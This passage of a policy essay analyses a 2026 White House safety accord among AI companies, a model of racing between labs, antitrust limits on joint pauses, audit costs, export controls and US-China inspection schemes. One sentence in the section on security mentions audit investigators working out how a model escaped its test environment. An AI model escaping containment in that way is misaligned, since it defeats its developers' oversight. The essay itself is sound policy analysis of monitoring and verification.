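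The American AI industry's latest joint safety agreement uses none of these rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

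1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, but according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

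The Accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so both supporters of a slowdown and officials who reject one could sign or praise it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. He and Sacks seem to see the audits as a substitute for a slowdown, while Amodei sees them as preparation for one.

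The Accord partly protects a careful company's lead. All six signatories have promised to have an outside audit, so none of them should fall behind the others merely by having one. But the Accord doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be or how long work must stop if it goes badly, so a company with a six-week audit could still lose ground to one that hired a friendly auditor for three days. Amazon and the Chinese developers didn't sign.

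Gan argues that the Accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race. A company that speeds up still gains as much as before, because the Accord leaves it free to decide how much computing power to use for capability research. Audits can make a company do more safety work, but in Gan's model of three equal companies, they respond by racing faster:

| Share of computing for safety research | Share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
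|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

If a common rule limited capability research and companies spent 25 per cent on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent. Audits might instead make safety research more productive, for example by showing researchers which faults matter. Doubling that productivity would reduce the risk to 32 per cent if companies kept to their old speed, but they would speed up and bring the risk back to 44 per cent.

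Companies would probably speed up less than Gan's model predicts. In the last row of the table, they spend all of their computing power on research and safety and none on customers, which they can do because the model gives them no income from customers during the race. A real company has bills to pay and would be reluctant to give up its sales. The model also leaves out the most obvious benefit of an audit, the chance of finding a dangerous fault in time. It is therefore better evidence that audits alone won't remove the pressure to race than of how much good audits do.

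### Antitrust law

The companies might agree among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

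The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but high if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

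The features that would make a joint pause work are the ones most likely to expose companies to antitrust liability. Firm commitments, duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties all help prove that an agreement exists. A company might reply that the agreement protects the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic, but a company could still face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

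A careful company can therefore pause alone with little legal risk, although this is the kind of pause that loses it the most lead. It faces a serious legal risk if it asks its rivals to pause too. The Accord carries less legal risk because it concerns safety controls and not output, although Gan notes that the regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns.

The government could fix much of this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the antitrust laws, are already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could say when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits. State attorneys general and private parties could still sue. Felstead considers a law requiring pauses the cleanest solution, since companies that obey it aren't conspiring with each other, but he doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon.

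### Small companies and rules written by large ones

A compulsory audit can itself reduce competition. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20 per cent from a start-up with sales of $100 million. A common audit fund would help here too, if each company contributed in proportion to its revenue.

Exempting small companies from audits altogether would be simpler, but a small company can build a dangerous model. IFP wants early measures to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few firms. Exempting companies with low revenue would help with the second aim but hurt the first. It would serve both aims better to exempt less capable models, because most start-ups don't build frontier models and those that do would face the same checks as everyone else.

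More broadly, Karpf argues that the largest companies shouldn't design their own regulation. He believes Amodei is sincere but notes that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, which already carries out many of the tests it wants the law to require. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more with its existing powers to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

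Parts of Amodei's plan do go against his company's interests. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he says that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks that lawsuits aren't enough on their own. A waiting period would also hurt Anthropic more than most companies while it has the best models. Karpf is still right that a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is good. Legislators can reduce the problem by having an agency set the standards, with small companies and outside researchers taking part.

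### Protecting the lead over China

None of these American rules would bind a Chinese developer. A government that expects such rules to slow its own companies can try to lengthen their lead first, or make their work harder to copy. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three export-control bills that Amodei has endorsed.

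IFP recommends closing gaps in the controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It also wants government agencies to help companies stop foreign rivals from distilling their models, and to agree on security guidelines for model parameters, which they would first test in a government facility.

In Gan's scenario of a foreign follower, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader gains more than twice as much time as halving the growth of its research capacity, because the follower keeps the chips it already has. The comparison doesn't account for how hard each would be to achieve, and preventing theft by a determined state may be very hard. Export controls can also encourage a rival to find its own suppliers, as American satellite rules encouraged Europeans to design satellites without American parts.

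An audit is a good time to improve security, because investigators working out how a model escaped its test environment will often find weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could use too. Fixing them can also make the company's work harder to steal.

### American and Chinese inspectors

The United States could avoid losing ground to China if both countries slowed down together and each could verify that the other was keeping its word. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could do this simply by sending people to check. Many people instead expect verification to take years of research, because neither country wants to reveal its secrets and a government might feed false data to any monitoring device.

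Under this proposal, inspectors from each country would work inside the other's AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. With AI agents helping them search the records, inspectors could check whether the largest computing jobs were capability research and how long AI agents worked without supervision. AI companies already keep detailed logs for their own purposes, so inspections could start without new technology.

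Inspectors would also have to look for secret projects. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could ask them for complete production and sales records. Inspectors would compare those records with the chips in known data centres, and check satellite images and electricity use for signs of other data centres. They should find a giant training run more easily this way than a small team testing new methods.

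The most serious objection to inspection is that the inspectors would be spies. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies already leak so much, through staff who change jobs, published research and hacking, that inspection would make little difference. That may be true today, but inspection would make more difference if American companies improved their security as IFP recommends. By Gan's catch-up equation, if inspection doubled the rate at which China learned from American companies, a follower six months behind a halted leader would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve. This would do little harm while both countries kept the agreement, but if the agreement collapsed, America would have less time to respond.

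IFP favours a slower approach. It proposes that American and Chinese officials draft joint guidelines for managing rapid progress while researchers develop ways to verify an agreement, including a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully check. American intelligence agencies would meanwhile develop ways to monitor foreign computing without permission. The two governments have taken a small first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

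Inspectors could carry secrets out of an AI company more easily than out of a missile site. Supporters of inspection point to the nuclear arms race, when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites from the late 1980s despite their governments' deep distrust of each other. Counting missiles doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one, but an inspector in an AI company might learn a new training method that fits on a few pages.
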